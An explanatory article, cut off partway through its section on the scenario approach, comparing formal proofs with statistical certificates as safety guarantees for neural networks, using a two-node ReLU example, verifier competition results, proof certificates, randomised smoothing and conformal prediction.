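# Formal proofs and statistical certificates as safety guarantees for learned systems

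## What it means for a learned system to satisfy a constraint

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Most learned systems today are neural networks, which engineers use to recognise images, translate text, control robots and, in prototypes, advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Many of these uses require assurance that the system will stay within a limit, and either a formal proof or a statistical certificate can support that assurance. A formal proof establishes, by mathematical or exhaustive symbolic reasoning, that the limit holds for every input in a stated set. A statistical certificate infers from samples that violations are rare under a stated distribution of inputs, with a stated chance that the inference is wrong. People say "the system satisfies the constraint" in both cases, but the difference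 matters more when a system runs billions of times, faces people who search for its failures, or changes itself after approval.

A constraint is a condition that a system's behaviour must meet. "Safety" is a looser term. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, found no single definition of it. Participants' uses ranged from a car never exceeding the speed limit to bad things not happening. Unlike the speed limit, "bad things" must be defined more precisely before it can be used in a proof or a test.

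A constraint also needs an input domain, the stated set of inputs that the guarantee covers. A specification states the constraint and its domain formally. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y, where f is the network, X the input domain and Y the set of acceptable outputs. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the example of a collision-avoidance network that scores each possible steering action and selects the one with the lowest score. The score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500 whenever the intruding aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and slow (a speed of at most 60) and the network's own aircraft is fast (at least 1,145). A proof of this would not cover an intruder at 50,000 feet, because that distance is outside the input domain.

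### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network passes a list of numbers through layers of nodes. Each node multiplies its inputs by fixed factors called weights, adds the results (usually with a constant), and applies a simple function to the sum. A very common function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples.

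Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, so that the input domain is the unit square. It has two ReLU nodes with weights of 1 and −1, and its output is their sum:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

One node outputs the difference between the inputs and the other outputs zero, so y = |x₁ − x₂|. For instance, at (0.7, 0.2) the nodes output 0.5 and 0.

The claim "y is at most 1" is true everywhere on the square, because two numbers between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1. The claim "y is at most 0.999" is false, but it fails only where one input exceeds the other by more than 0.999, which happens near the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each failing region is a right triangle with two sides of length 0.001, so the two together cover one millionth of the square. A test on a thousand random points from the square will almost certainly find no violation of either claim.

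### Four claims behind one phrase

Let c be the limit on the output and D a probability distribution over the input domain. The violation rate is the probability that the network breaks the constraint on an input drawn from D, and ε is the highest violation rate that a claim allows. "The network satisfies the constraint" can mean any of the following.

| Claim | Formula | Verdict on "y is at most 0.999", with D uniform on the square |
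|---|---|---|
| Universal | f(x) ≤ c for every x in X | False |
| Probabilistic | P[f(x) ≤ c] ≥ 1 − ε, for x from D | True for any ε of one millionth or more |
| Average | E[f(x)] ≤ c, for x from D | True, since the average of y is 1/3 |
| Tested | f(t₁) ≤ c, …, f(tₙ) ≤ c, for test inputs t₁ to tₙ | True for 99.9% of random sets of a thousand points |

The universal claim implies the other three as long as D and the test inputs stay inside the domain, but none of the three implies the universal claim.

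A probabilistic claim can be true while the universal claim is false, even when ε is zero. For example, "y is strictly below 1" fails only at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Two points have no area, so a uniform draw satisfies the claim with probability 1, but the universal claim is still false. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) measures the gap using the lowest level that a quantity exceeds with probability at most ε. For the example network, this level is 1 − √ε, which is 1 when ε is zero, 0.999 when ε is one millionth and 0.9 when ε is one in a hundred. The output is therefore at most 0.9 with 99% probability, even though it can reach 1.

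Averages and probabilities constrain each other only loosely. Because y is never negative, Markov's inequality bounds the probability of exceeding c by the average divided by c. With an average of 1/3 and a limit of 0.999, this bound is about one in three, while the true violation rate is one in a million. A small violation rate limits the average only if there is also a known limit on how large the violating outputs can get. The two claims coincide when each input is scored 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, because the average score is then the violation rate. An error rate on a benchmark therefore estimates the probability of a violation, while an average output or reward generally does not.

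The tested claim doesn't logically imply anything about inputs outside the tests. It would be equivalent to the universal claim if the tests covered the whole domain, but as Liu and colleagues point out, a network's input space is effectively infinite. Whether test results are evidence for a probabilistic claim depends on how the testers chose the inputs. Independent draws from D support an inference about D. A thousand inputs that an engineer thought worth trying may be better at finding bugs, but they don't support that inference.

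*Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) argues for a weaker claim than the universal one, because worst-case definitions are too strong for practical networks to meet and real inputs come from distributions with no adversary behind them. Robey and colleagues add that training against the worst case lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. These are decent reasons when inputs do come from such a distribution, but when an adversary chooses the input, D no longer describes what the network will receive.

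### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". A sound verifier never returns "holds" for a network that violates the constraint. Given enough time, a complete verifier settles every query it accepts with either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in the domain that violates the constraint. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

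Definitions of completeness vary. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier complete if it confirms every true property. They observe that this definition includes a program that searches for bad inputs and approves any property for which it finds none. If such a program tested a thousand random points on the example network, it would nearly always approve "y is at most 0.999". Unsoundness is a more serious fault than incompleteness because it lets bad systems through rather than just wasting time.

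The annual competition for neural network verifiers penalises wrong answers but not missing ones. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When tools disagree, the burden of proof falls on the tool that reports a violation, since the organisers can check its counterexample by running the network on it. For example, one run on the input (0.9999, 0) is enough to refute "y is at most 0.999", although no single run could establish that "y is at most 1".

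Even that check can wrongly accept a counterexample. Earlier editions of the competition allowed counterexamples to miss by a small numerical tolerance. Under such a rule, the corner (1, 0), where y is exactly 1, could be accepted as a counterexample to the true claim that y is at most 1. In 2026, a tool still avoided the penalty if its counterexample missed by up to 0.0001 on the output, but such a counterexample could no longer overturn another tool's proof.

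### Where the probability comes from

A probabilistic guarantee can involve three sources of randomness that are easy to confuse: the inputs, the sample used to compute the certificate, and the system itself.

The violation rate ε concerns the inputs. It depends on the network and the distribution together, so the same weights have a different ε under a different D. Suppose that inputs to the example network come not from the whole square but uniformly from a tiny square of side 0.001 in the corner at (1, 0). The violation rate for "y is at most 0.999" jumps from one millionth to one half. (Much of the verification literature uses ε for something else, the size of a permitted disturbance to an input.)

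The confidence error δ concerns the luck of the sample. Usually nobody knows the true violation rate, so a tester infers a bound on it from n random draws, and those draws may be unrepresentative. Even a million uniform draws miss both bad corners of the example about 37% of the time. A statistical certificate therefore has one probability inside another:

P over samples [ P over inputs [violation] ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

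The parameter δ bounds how often the procedure would produce a false certificate if repeated on many fresh samples, not the chance that the next input fails. More data can shrink δ, or support a smaller ε at the same δ, but it does not change how prone the network is to violations. In the learning theory term "probably approximately correct", "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

Randomness inside the system can also produce different outputs for the same input. Chatbots commonly pick their words by weighted random choice. In a Bayesian neural network, the weights follow a probability distribution. Ordinary networks can vary too, because parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order from run to run and computer arithmetic rounds at each step. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. In double precision, the result is 0 if the machine adds the 1 first, because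 2⁵³ + 1 rounds down to 2⁵³, and 1 if it subtracts first.

Whoever writes the specification has to decide whether to allow some probability of failure on each input. Szász and colleagues don't allow it. They require the constraint to hold for every input and every output that the system has any chance of producing. Suppose a hardware fault adds 0.01 to y in one run out of a hundred, and that this makes "y is at most 1" fail in those runs at the fixed input (1, 0). The probability of failure comes from the fault, not from random inputs or sampling. The constraint is broken under the stricter reading, but under the looser one it holds at that input with probability 99%.

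### A proof can have a probability in its conclusion

The example network's violation rate of one millionth was calculated from the area of two triangles, without sampling, so there is no δ. "Under the uniform distribution, the violation rate is exactly one millionth" is a theorem, and its derivation is a formal proof of a probabilistic claim. A tester who drew ten million points and inferred an upper bound of, for example, two millionths would have a statistical certificate for much the same claim, with some chance that an unrepresentative sample had made the bound wrong.

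*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) distinguishes "sound" methods, whose bounds on a probability are certain to hold, from "probably sound" ones, whose bounds hold only with a preset probability. The paper's own method, which is sound, divides the input space into pieces, bounds the network's output on each piece and adds up the probabilities. One application is checking a fairness rule for hiring or credit, under which the chance of a "yes" for disadvantaged applicants must be at least 0.8 times the chance for advantaged ones. No single applicant's result can violate this rule, because it constrains probabilities across groups, so a proof that a network satisfies it must also be about probabilities.

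Certainty of this kind can take a long time to compute. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compares methods for mapping the inputs that lead a network to unsafe actions. On one benchmark, VCAS, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling-based method took 0.65 seconds and recovered 90.48% of the unsafe region with an error of 0.02%. Better algorithms narrow this gap in speed on some problems. Boetius and colleagues needed 21 seconds on average for a collision-avoidance case study that took an earlier tool 33 minutes. Neither exact nor sampled bounds help with the choice of D, and a theorem about uniform inputs, though still true, may be irrelevant when the inputs in use are not uniform.

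### Why learned systems raise the problem

In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a small program computes factorials. Albarghouthi recounts that he reasoned about each instruction and combined the results into a proof of the whole program. This was possible because the factorial is defined independently of the program. There is no such definition for recognising a cat, which is why we train a network to do it. Specifications for learned systems therefore describe only parts of good behaviour, such as obeying a speed limit or giving an image the same label when its brightness changes. Albarghouthi is among those who think choosing these parts is harder than verifying them.

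Inspecting a network's weights does little to show which rules it follows. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017), an early paper on proving properties of ReLU networks, notes that networks are trained on a finite set of examples but expected to behave correctly on new inputs, and that the structure of a large network is incomprehensible to humans. Its test case was a family of 45 collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU nodes each, which compressed a very large table of written rules. Even with those rules available, an engineer cannot point to the weight that stands for a given rule, and a network that approximates the table can break a rule that the table obeyed.

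The example network shows this on a small scale. Someone set its weights by hand to 1 and −1, and it is easy to see from them that "y is at most 1" holds. A network that learned the same function from examples might end up with a weight of 1.001 on x₁ in the first node. Its outputs would match |x₁ − x₂| to within 0.001, but "y is at most 1" would be false on about half a millionth of the square. A reviewer reading the weights would have no comment or line of code giving the intended value to compare with 1.001.

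## How formal verification covers every input

A verifier uses algebra to search for inputs that violate a constraint, because no number of test runs can cover a continuous input domain. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) formulates this search as checking whether any input in the domain satisfies both the network's equations and the negation of the constraint. If one does, the verifier returns it as a counterexample. If the verifier proves that none does, the constraint holds for the whole domain.

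For the example network and the claim "y is at most 1", the verifier looks for numbers that satisfy all of these at once:

- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 (the input domain)
- s₁ = x₁ − x₂ and s₂ = x₂ − x₁ (the sums inside the two nodes)
- z₁ = ReLU(s₁) and z₂ = ReLU(s₂) (the nodes' outputs)
- y = z₁ + z₂
- y > 1 (the negated constraint)

The ReLUs make the problem hard. Everything else is linear, meaning it only involves adding, subtracting, multiplying by fixed numbers and comparing. Standard solvers handle linear systems quickly, even with thousands of variables.

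### Encoding the ReLUs

A ReLU node is either off, with s ≤ 0 and z = 0, or on, with s ≥ 0 and z = s. Both rules are linear, so the whole network is a linear function for any one activation pattern, which is a list of which nodes are on. In the example, when x₁ exceeds x₂, only the first node is on and y = x₁ − x₂. When x₂ exceeds x₁, only the second is on and y = x₂ − x₁. The patterns with both nodes on or both off occur only on the diagonal, where x₁ = x₂ and y is zero.

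One way to search through the patterns is with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which handles formulas that mix true-or-false variables with arithmetic. Each ReLU gets a variable that imposes the "on" rule when true and the "off" rule when false. The solver assigns some of these variables, checks whether any numbers satisfy the resulting linear system, and backtracks if none do. NeuralSAT, a verifier built this way, also records combinations of assignments that led to a contradiction so that it can avoid repeating them.

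Mixed-integer linear programming does the same job with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. Suppose we know that a node's sum s always lies between l and u. Four inequalities then describe its ReLU exactly:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ s,  z ≤ uδ,  z ≤ s − l(1 − δ)

With δ = 1, the last inequality becomes z ≤ s, which together with z ≥ s forces z = s. With δ = 0, the third inequality becomes z ≤ 0, which forces z = 0. Gokavarapu proves that the SMT and mixed-integer versions of a query have the same answer whenever l and u are valid.

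The encoding is exact only if the bounds are valid for every node. In the example, the correct values are l = −1 and u = 1. Suppose a bug sets u to 0.5 for both nodes. Since s ≤ z ≤ 0.5, the encoding leaves out every input where x₁ and x₂ differ by more than 0.5, and even a correct solver will "prove" the false claim that y is at most 0.6.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation computes these bounds layer by layer. The simplest version tracks an interval for each quantity. In the example, x₁ and x₂ lie in [0, 1], so s₁ and s₂ lie in [−1, 1], z₁ and z₂ lie in [0, 1], and y lies in [0, 2]. This bound does not settle whether y is at most 1. It is too high because interval arithmetic allows both nodes to output 1 at once, even though x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ cannot both equal 1.

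The method is still sound because the computed interval always contains every output the network can produce, though it may contain others as well. A single pass would have proved "y is at most 2" or any weaker claim, and disproved any limit below the whole interval, such as "y is at most −1". When the limit falls inside the interval, the answer is "unknown".

Tighter methods keep track of how the quantities depend on each other. If l is negative and u is positive, the graph of a ReLU between them is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest triangle around it satisfies z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and

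z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

Gokavarapu shows that no convex region (one without dents) can be tighter if we know only l and u. In the example, the upper edges are z₁ ≤ (s₁ + 1)/2 and z₂ ≤ (s₂ + 1)/2. Since s₂ = −s₁, adding them gives y ≤ 1, which proves the claim without checking any activation patterns.

Even so, the triangles are loose in places. On the diagonal, where the true output is 0, they allow each node to output up to 1/2, so the bound on y there is still 1. In a deep network, loose bounds on one layer also loosen the bounds on the next. α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competition in 2025 and 2026, reduces this looseness by bounding each ReLU from below with a line of adjustable slope. It adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent on a graphics processor to make the final bound as tight as it can.

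### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose to settle a query, the verifier can split the query and try again on the parts. In the example, interval bounds gave only y ≤ 2, so a verifier that uses them splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, the first node is on and the second is off, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1 − 0 = 1. Where x₁ ≤ x₂, the same argument gives y = x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1. The two halves cover the whole square, so this proves that y is at most 1.

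This procedure is called branch and bound. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a queue of subproblems that starts with the original query. The verifier takes a subproblem and computes a margin, which measures how far the bounds stay within the constraint. If the margin is at least 0, the verifier discards the subproblem. Otherwise it picks a ReLU and adds two new subproblems to the queue, one with that ReLU on and one with it off. If the queue empties, the constraint holds. For "y is at most 1" with interval bounds, the margin is −1 for the whole square and 0 for each half, so the verifier discards both halves.

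The claim "y is at most 0.999" is false. The bound in each half is still 1, so the verifier can't prove the claim in either half. No ReLUs are left to split, so y equals x₁ − x₂ exactly in the first half, and a linear solver finds its maximum there at (1, 0). The verifier runs the network on (1, 0), gets y = 1 and returns that input as a counterexample.

Many tools search for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. Starting from (0.6, 0.4), for instance, the output rises fastest when x₁ goes up and x₂ goes down at the same rate, and following that direction leads to (1, 0). This search is fast, but failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists.

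Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because the splitting has to end. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear, and a linear solver can solve the remaining problem. Verifiers can split the input domain instead of the ReLUs, which often works well for networks with few inputs.

### Why the cost explodes

Each ReLU can double the number of cases. The collision-avoidance networks in the Reluplex paper have 300 ReLUs each, which gives 2³⁰⁰ possible activation patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of these patterns match no input, and good bounds eliminate huge groups of the others at once. Ren and colleagues report search trees of 163 to 2,535 nodes for α,β-CROWN on five small image classifiers. They also found that the margin usually rises steadily as splits accumulate, so their own verifier skips ahead several splits at a time. This cut average verification time by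 17% to 30% on 500 problems, but in the worst case the number of cases still doubles with each ReLU.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a program can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but a method that always found counterexamples quickly when they existed would also quickly solve thousands of other hard problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

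A ReLU network can encode the logic puzzle 3-SAT, in which the task is to set a list of variables to true or false so that every clause, such as "a or not b or c", contains at least one true part. With true written as 1 and false as 0, the node ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. The full network has a single hidden layer, with one such node for each clause and two nodes for each variable to detect values other than 0 and 1. A counterexample to the claim "every input makes at least one clause fail" is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

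NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many useful queries are much easier, as the same collision-avoidance networks show. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools solved all 186 queries on these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per query. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware, but the algorithms have improved a lot too.

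Other queries still take a lot of computation, even for networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of six such image classifiers with 10,000 queries each. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per query and ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000, including 14% of the queries for one of the networks.

### What current tools can verify

Eight teams entered the 2025 competition and one withdrew. The participants chose the 16 benchmarks in the regular track by vote, and an extended track had 9. A benchmark is a set of related queries, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. The time limits within a benchmark could total at most six hours, so most were short, for example 20 seconds per query for a sentence classifier, 100 seconds for some image classifiers and 480 seconds for traffic signs.

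α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 regular queries, or 95%, with either a proof or a counterexample. The results varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Claim to prove or refute | Settled by α,β-CROWN in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Turn advisories follow a rule over ranges of five flight readings | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | Every point in a box of sentence encodings gets the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
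| Cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | A safety condition holds over a controller's whole bounded state space | 12 of 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small pixel changes do not alter an image's label | 129 of 200 |
| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | Pixel changes of up to 1/255 do not alter an image's label | 125 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them do not alter an image's label | 18 of 18 |

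The overall figure of 95% depends partly on the safeNLP benchmark, which supplies 40% of the regular queries and uses tiny networks. Without it, the share falls to 92%. But the CIFAR-100 and ViT benchmarks exclude queries that simple bounds could already prove, so their results look worse than they would on ordinary queries.

The table also shows that a network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every query about VGG-16 but only 62.5% of those about vision transformers, which have less than a thousandth as many parameters. In some of the VGG-16 queries, only a single pixel can change, so the region to cover is small.

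Most claims in the competition are about local robustness, meaning that no change within a stated size alters the label of one particular image. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs, but all of them are near that one image. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. To assess a whole test set, researchers verify the images one at a time and count the successes. One classifier of small colour photographs in the 2026 competition labels 84% of its test images correctly. The verifier could also prove the label stable against pixel changes of up to 2/255 for 66% of the images. For a similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57% and 35%.

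A few benchmarks check broader properties. The ACAS Xu properties cover wide ranges of flight conditions. Cersyve covers every state that a simulated controller could be in, because its networks act as safety certificates (barrier certificates are the best-known kind), which are useful only if they hold everywhere. These networks have only two to six inputs. Other benchmarks check that a prediction always rises when a given input rises, or that a network's plan for a power grid stays close to the grid's physical limits.

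The 2026 competition was larger, with 24 regular benchmarks and 3,373 regular queries. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of these, or 94%. The slight drop from 2025 does not mean that the tools got worse, since the regular track now included several of the harder benchmarks, including ViT. The entry SuperSimple, which only searches for counterexamples and propagates bounds without splitting, settled 46% of the queries, which gives some idea of how much splitting contributes.

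Language models are far larger than any network in these competitions. The largest in both years was VGG-16, with 138 million parameters. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion, more than a thousand times as many, and some open models now have about a trillion. Language models are also transformers, which multiply parts of their input by each other, so fixing every ReLU as on or off does not make them linear. The ViT benchmark had to use transformers shrunk to two or three layers, and the best tool still left more than a third of the queries unresolved.

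The benchmark closest to language is safeNLP, which deals with harmful medical advice and with chatbots admitting that they are not human. The verified part is a classifier with 128 ReLUs that takes 30 numbers as input. A separate language model turns each sentence into those numbers, and the proof doesn't cover that model.

### Wrong answers

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it, and the tools in the competition make mistakes. In 2025, the organisers first accepted a counterexample only if it violated the constraint with no tolerance when they replayed it. They counted 62 wrong answers in the regular track, including violations reported without a valid counterexample. When they rescored the results and let counterexamples miss by up to one millionth, to allow for rounding differences between machines, the number of wrong answers rose to 495.

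Of these, 437 came from SobolBox. It samples inputs, climbs towards the most extreme outputs it can find, and answers "holds" if none of them breaks the constraint. Its author describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. On a benchmark of 100 logic puzzles encoded as networks, with known answers, SobolBox got 10 right and 33 wrong, while three of the other tools got all 100 right. A satisfying assignment may be a single point among billions, so a sampler can easily miss it.

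Tools designed to be sound also made errors. SoundnessBench contains a hidden counterexample in every one of its 50 queries, so an answer of "holds" probably indicates a bug. CORA gave that answer 18 times and NeuralSAT 12 times. Both tools earned points for these answers under exact replay, but with the tolerance of one millionth, their counts of wrong answers rose by exactly 18 and 12.

NNV had 19 wrong answers under the looser rule, all on CIFAR-100, where it had reported 190 proofs in 200 queries. NNV includes a sampling-based method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, so at least some of its "proofs" were probably statistical certificates, which the competition's answer format does not distinguish from proofs.

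In 2026, α,β-CROWN had one wrong answer, NeuralSAT had 94 and Agate, a newcomer, had 955. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second. It is not on the list of tools with wrong answers, but anyone who relies on its proofs has to trust a large program that an AI system wrote.

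### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the system on it, but when a verifier answers that a property holds, users normally have to trust the verifier. A proof-producing verifier exports its reasoning as a certificate that a much smaller program can check.

The certificates rest on a result about linear inequalities called Farkas' lemma. If a system of inequalities has no solution, there is always a way to multiply each one by a number that is zero or positive and add them up so that the result is an obvious contradiction. Suppose we want to prove that y never reaches 1.001 in the half of the square where y = x₁ − x₂. The relevant inequalities are:

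- x₁ ≤ 1
- −x₂ ≤ 0
- −x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1.001 (this is the negated claim, y ≥ 1.001, rearranged)

Multiplying each of the three inequalities by 1 and adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.001, which is false, so no input in this half satisfies all three. The certificate is the list of multipliers (1, 1, 1).

Gokavarapu's checker for these certificates is ten lines long. It checks that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel, and that the number on the right is below zero. Changing the second multiplier to 2 would make the sum −x₂ ≤ −0.001, and the checker would reject the certificate because the variables would no longer cancel. A related kind of certificate proves a bound directly. For example, the first two inequalities add up to x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, which is the claim "y is at most 1" for this half.

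The check does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. The verifier can use fast, approximate arithmetic as long as the multipliers it exports are rational numbers (ratios of whole numbers), which the checker can add and multiply without rounding. The certificates can also be short, because a system with d variables never needs more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers. The example has two variables and uses three multipliers.

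Certificates would also catch the faulty bound of u = 0.5 from earlier, if the verifier had to justify each bound it used. To certify s₁ ≤ 0.5, it would need multipliers that derive x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.5 from the limits of the square. No such multipliers exist, because x₁ − x₂ can reach 1. A certificate for the final step alone would not be enough, since that step can follow validly from a false bound.

A search that splits a query into cases needs a certificate for every branch. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) arranges these certificates in a tree that follows the splits. If each split covers every case of the query above it and each final branch has a valid certificate, then the constraint holds for the whole domain. The example would need only two certificates, one for each half of the square. A harder query could need thousands, and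 no known form of proof stays short for every network. The paper outlines an experimental protocol for this design, so its contribution so far is a precise account of what a checkable proof must contain.

A valid certificate means users don't have to trust the verifier, but they still have to check that the certificate's inequalities describe the right network and specification. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its numbers. The competition does not yet require certificates, though Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues both describe such a requirement as a longer-term goal.

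## How statistical certificates are computed

A tester who runs a network on random inputs and sees no violation has learned something about the violation rate. The simplest statistical certificate, the zero-failure bound, puts a number on it. Let p be the true violation rate under the distribution D. One random input passes with probability 1 − p, so N independent inputs all pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is greater than some ε, that probability is below (1 − ε)ᴺ. Setting this expression equal to the confidence error δ and solving for ε gives

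ε = 1 − δ^(1/N) ≤ ln(1/δ)/N

A network whose violation rate exceeds ε = ln(1/δ)/N has less than a δ chance of passing all N tests. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), ln(1/δ) is about 3, so passing all N tests certifies a violation rate of at most about 3/N.

The claim "y is at most 0.999" fails for the example network on one millionth of the square. A tester who draws 3,000 uniform points has about a 99.7% chance of seeing no violation, and can then state with 95% confidence that the violation rate under the uniform distribution is below one in a thousand. That statement is true, though the actual rate is a thousand times lower. The same 3,000 points would support the same statement about "y is at most 1", which has no violations.

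A tester needs about 3 million points for a 95% chance of hitting one of the bad corners. Certifying a violation rate of one in a million also takes about 3 million clean points, but if the true rate is one in a million, only 5% of testers will get a clean run. To pass a zero-failure test 95% of the time, a network needs a true violation rate about 58 times lower than the rate the test certifies.

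Testers can allow for some failures. If k of the N samples violate the constraint, the bound is the ε that solves

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = δ, summing over i from 0 to k

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. Three violations in 3,000 samples give a bound of about 0.0026 at 95% confidence, compared with 0.001 for none.

Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra samples than lowering the certified violation rate. Going from 95% to 99.9999% confidence takes 4.6 times as many violation-free samples, but certifying a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many. The formula does not depend on the network's size, so the bound works just as well for a language model with a trillion parameters, as long as someone can draw inputs from D and recognise a violation. The draws must be independent, and the network must not change in response to them. A developer who retrains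 the network after a failed test needs a fresh sample, because the old one influenced the retraining.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies that a label stays the same in a region around one input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave its standard form in 2019. Their method turns any classifier into a smoothed one. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs the original classifier on the noisy copies, and returns the most common label.

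Let p be the probability that the original classifier gives the top label to a noisy copy of x. If p is above 1/2, the smoothed classifier keeps that label for every change to x of length up to

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Length here means straight-line distance. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve; for example, Φ⁻¹(0.975) is about 1.96.

The formula can be derived by picturing the noisy copies as a cloud centred on x. Moving x by a distance r moves the whole cloud by r, and some copies may cross into a region with another label. Among all classifiers with the same p, the top label loses the most votes when the boundary is flat and at right angles to the movement. The centre of the cloud starts Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from that boundary and moves r/σ standard deviations closer. The top label keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary, at r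 = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it from sampled votes. If 1,000 noisy copies of an image all get the label "stop sign" and δ = 0.001, the zero-failure bound gives p ≥ 0.9931, so R = 2.46σ. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the number that Cohen and his co-authors sampled, the bound rises to p ≥ 0.99993 and R to 3.8σ, so a hundred times as much computation increases the certified radius by only about half.

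The tester may then claim that no change of length up to R alters the smoothed classifier's label for this image. The procedure produces a false claim at most once in a thousand certifications. The claim covers every point within the radius, including any an adversary picks, because the geometric argument is a proof and only p comes from sampling. It also needs no assumption about which images will turn up in use. The tester knows the noise distribution exactly, having generated the noise, but rarely knows D exactly.

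The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original one. The smoothed classifier has to sample votes for each image, so any answer has some chance of differing from the true majority. A larger σ extends the radius for a given p but also obscures the images, which makes the classifier less accurate.

### Conformal prediction

The zero-failure bound takes a fixed limit and estimates how often the network breaks it. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, takes a fixed failure rate α and finds a limit to match. The tester computes a score for each of n calibration inputs, such as the network's output y, and sorts the scores. The limit q is the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ from the bottom, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input,

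P(new score ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

The proof only requires the inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, although the cards are not independent. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the combined ranking, so it falls at or below q with probability at least ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

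With 99 uniform points for the example network and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest output, usually near 0.78. The guarantee is that the output stays at or below q at least 95% of the time, averaged over calibration samples and new inputs. There is no separate δ because the probability covers the calibration sample and the new input together. For a particular sample, the failure rate may be higher than α. About one in forty samples of 99 points gives a limit that later inputs exceed more than 10% of the time, and a tester with only one sample cannot tell whether it is one of those.

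A guarantee that holds on average needs fewer samples than one that holds with high confidence. With 999 calibration points and α = 0.001, q is the largest score, and the next input's score exceeds it at most one time in a thousand on average. The zero-failure bound needs about 3,000 points to certify the same rate at 95% confidence.

The guarantee is also an average over all kinds of input. If 5% of a camera's photographs are taken at night, a limit with 95% coverage could fail on every one of them. Inputs are not exchangeable when they drift over time or depend on the network's earlier outputs, so conformal methods for control policies need additional techniques.

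### The scenario approach

Engineers sometimes want to use the same sample to learn something and to certify it, because each data point is expensive to collect. The zero-failure bound does not allow this, but the scenario approach from control engineering does, though it gives a weaker bound.

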